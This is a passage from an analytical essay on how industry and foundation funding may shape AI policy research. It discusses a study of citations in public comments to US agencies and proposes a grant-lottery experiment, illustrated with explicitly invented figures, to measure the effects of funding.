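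All 27 mechanisms concern companies and the officials who deal with them. The list doesn't include foundations as a source of influence, although they pay for much of GovAI's work and used to pay for nearly all of CSET's. Foundations, including the MacArthur Foundation and part of Pierre Omidyar's group, also support Birhane's laboratory. Their support doesn't make the list wrong, but it may help explain why a study of company influence received funding.

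### What reaches the regulators

Tran and colleagues, at the University of Washington, studied the references in public comments to American agencies about AI. When an agency proposes a rule or asks for information, it opens a public file, called a docket, to which anyone can send comments. The team collected 13,698 comments from 40 AI dockets at ten agencies, and had 2,664 left after removing mass campaigns, attachments and comments shorter than two pages. They used a language model to extract the references and checked its output against 107 comments that people had marked up by hand.

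They then asked how many references each kind of commenter gave. Long comments contain more references, and some organisations write longer comments than others, so the statistical model compares comments of the same length. It also accounts for repeat comments by the same organisation and for differences in how many references dockets invite.

The results are rate ratios, which divide the expected count for one group by the expected count for another. In the model, the expected count for a business comment of typical length is about four references. The ratio for universities is 2.4, so a university comment of the same length would have between nine and ten on average. The 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 3.3, so the data are compatible with an average of about seven to thirteen references for universities, but hardly with the four expected for businesses.

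| Commenter | All references, compared with business | Research articles, compared with business | Share of cited research that was its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 (1.7 to 3.3) | 8.2 (4.6 to 14.6) | 40% |
| Civil society | 2.3 (1.8 to 3.0) | 3.4 (2.2 to 5.3) | 14% |
| Government | 2.2 (1.3 to 3.6) | 5.6 (2.2 to 14.3) | 16% |
| Trade association | 1.7 (1.3 to 2.1) | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.8) | 2% |
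| Business | 1 | 1 | 16% |
| Individual | 0.6 (0.5 to 0.8) | 0.6 (0.4 to 1.0) | not given |

Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did (Tran and colleagues give the ratio as 8.16 in one place and 7.84 in another), but they did not cite significantly more laws, government documents or websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited more than three times as many legal sources as the businesses did, perhaps because companies leave the legal argument to their associations.

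Forty-two per cent of the research that commenters cited had not yet been peer reviewed, and the share did not differ reliably between universities and businesses. This may be unavoidable in a field that moves so fast, but it means that officials reading an institute's report often can't rely on a journal to have checked the new research it cites.

### Universities citing themselves

When universities cited research in public comments, 40% of it came from the university that submitted the comment. The share was between 14% and 16% for business, government and civil society. University comments therefore give regulators a selection of the literature weighted toward each university's own work.

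The 40% is a raw share, however, and Tran and colleagues counted a reference as a self-citation if any author of the cited work belonged to the commenter's organisation. If a Stanford lawyer cited a Stanford economist she had never met, that would count. Large universities employ thousands of researchers, so some of these citations would happen by chance. Publication databases also record the employers of academic authors better than those of people who write for company websites, which makes universities' self-citations easier to find. When Tran and colleagues modelled whether a comment cited its own organisation at all, they found no significant difference between any two kinds of commenter.

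Universities still cite more research than businesses when citations to their own work are excluded. A university comment cites about eight times as many research articles as a business comment of the same length. Outsiders wrote 60% of the articles universities cite and 84% of those businesses cite, so universities cite between five and six times as much outside research (8 × 0.60 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 5.7). This estimate is rough because it combines an adjusted ratio with unadjusted shares, but no plausible correction would put universities behind businesses.

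Only 38 commenters, 5% of the total, produced 55% of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Businesses cited their own research less often than universities did, but 64% of the research they cited this way had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

### Evidence against one kind of capture

Tran and colleagues tested for information capture, in which an industry overwhelms a regulator with more technical material than it can assess. Businesses cited less evidence than almost any other group, which counts against the theory in the case of public comments. It is also in tension with companies' demands for evidence-based policy.

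The count gives little evidence about other kinds of capture. Lobbyists work mainly in meetings, and a chief executive who can telephone a minister doesn't need to cite research. Companies can also make claims about their own products without citing anything, because nobody else has the data. The count would miss those claims, along with any technical reports that a company attached to its comment. The "business" category also covers any firm that commented on a docket about AI, including many that use the technology without building it.

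Evidence sent to an agency also may not change its rules. Tran and colleagues did not examine what each reference was meant to support, and many of the dockets have not led to a rule whose text could be checked. They describe work by Alexander Love, who studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two thirds of cases where an agency cited a public comment, it changed nothing binding in response. Agencies often cite comments they reject, perhaps to protect themselves in court. Institutes like to list their citations in government documents as proof of influence, but Love's result is a good reason to discount such lists. Research by Susan Webb Yackee and others, on rules outside AI, suggests that businesses have more effect on final rules than other commenters. If that is also true of AI, businesses have the most influence even though they cite the least.

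### A university is not a policy centre

None of these results is specifically about CSET or HAI. Tran and colleagues sorted organisations by US government industry codes, and they classified each unit of a larger body by what its parent does. A comment from CSET would therefore count as Georgetown's, in the same category as a medical school's comment about AI in hospitals. GovAI and AI Now have left their universities, so they would probably count as civil society. Two institutes that do nearly the same job could be put in different categories.

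This matters because a policy centre, unlike a university department, exists to influence decisions. It may also depend on one or two donors, and its main product is often its own reports, so its self-citation rate could be higher or lower than the 40% for universities. The comments are public, so someone could check by going through the university and civil society categories and marking the policy centres by hand.

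Alexander Furnas and colleagues studied think tanks in general, comparing the research cited by think tanks and congressional committees on the two sides of American politics. Only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides. This gives some reason to expect that institutes could each cite sound research and still give officials two almost separate accounts of what the research shows.

### Separating selection from persuasion

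None of these studies measures how much money policy institutes receive, from whom and for what, or shows whether funding changes what an AI researcher concludes.

Evidence from other fields makes the second gap a concern. Bak-Coleman and colleagues list several fields, including research on medicines, second-hand smoke and sugar, in which industry-funded studies reach conclusions that suit the industry. The money may have changed the scientists' conclusions, or the industry may have chosen scientists who were already likely to reach them. In research on drugs for irregular heartbeats, drug companies backed scientists whose methods tended to make the drugs look safe and effective, and those scientists then became prominent without anyone having to change their mind.

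An experiment could separate the two explanations. Suppose a foundation offers two-year grants for work on AI policy and receives 400 applications. Its staff are sure they want to fund 40 applicants and reject 300. They draw lots among the remaining 60, and 30 get grants. Readers who don't know who wrote or funded the work score everything the applicants wrote before and after the award, on questions chosen in advance. One question might be whether governments should license frontier models, with answers from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favour).

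Here are some invented results. Before the grants, the 400 applicants average 0.2, and the 40 automatic winners average 0.9. The difference of 0.7 is the selection effect. The lottery winners and losers both start at 0.5, as they should if the draw was fair. Two years later the winners average 0.8 and the losers 0.6. The losers' change shows how far opinion was moving anyway, so the effect of the money on people's views is

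(0.8 − 0.5) − (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.2.

The same lottery would also show how much more the winners published, which can shift a debate even when the persuasion effect is zero.

If scores typically drift by about half a point for reasons unrelated to the grant, a lottery with sixty people would have a margin of error of about 0.25 either way, so a difference of 0.2 could easily be luck. With 200 winners and 200 losers, the margin would fall to about 0.1. To reach that number, several funders would have to pool their programmes, or one would have to repeat the lottery for years. GovAI's heavily oversubscribed fellowships would suit the method, since it must turn away many people who are almost as good as those it accepts.

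The design has some weaknesses that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Applicants may adjust their views before they apply to please the foundation, so the first scores should come from work published before the programme existed. A fixed set of questions would also miss agenda capture, because someone who switches from writing about discrimination to writing about biological weapons may never change an opinion on either. The readers should therefore record subjects as well as positions.

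Researchers cannot assign institutes' core funding at random, but they can use changes in that funding as a rougher test of whether donors influence what institutes publish. CSET's recent list of donors includes Google.org and no longer includes Open Philanthropy. A researcher could compare what CSET published before and after that change on matters in which Google has a stake, and use centres whose donors did not change as a comparison. Repeating this for a dozen centres whose donors changed might show a pattern, though a single case would prove little.

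Incomplete data makes the institutes' funding hard to study. CSET publishes its donors in broad bands, and GovAI names its funders but not the amounts. Individuals' ties are also hard to trace. Casper and colleagues had to work out for themselves which of the people who wrote an article on evidence-based policy had their own companies. Each institute could fill the gaps in its own funding data by publishing a yearly table of every funder, the amount and the project it paid for.
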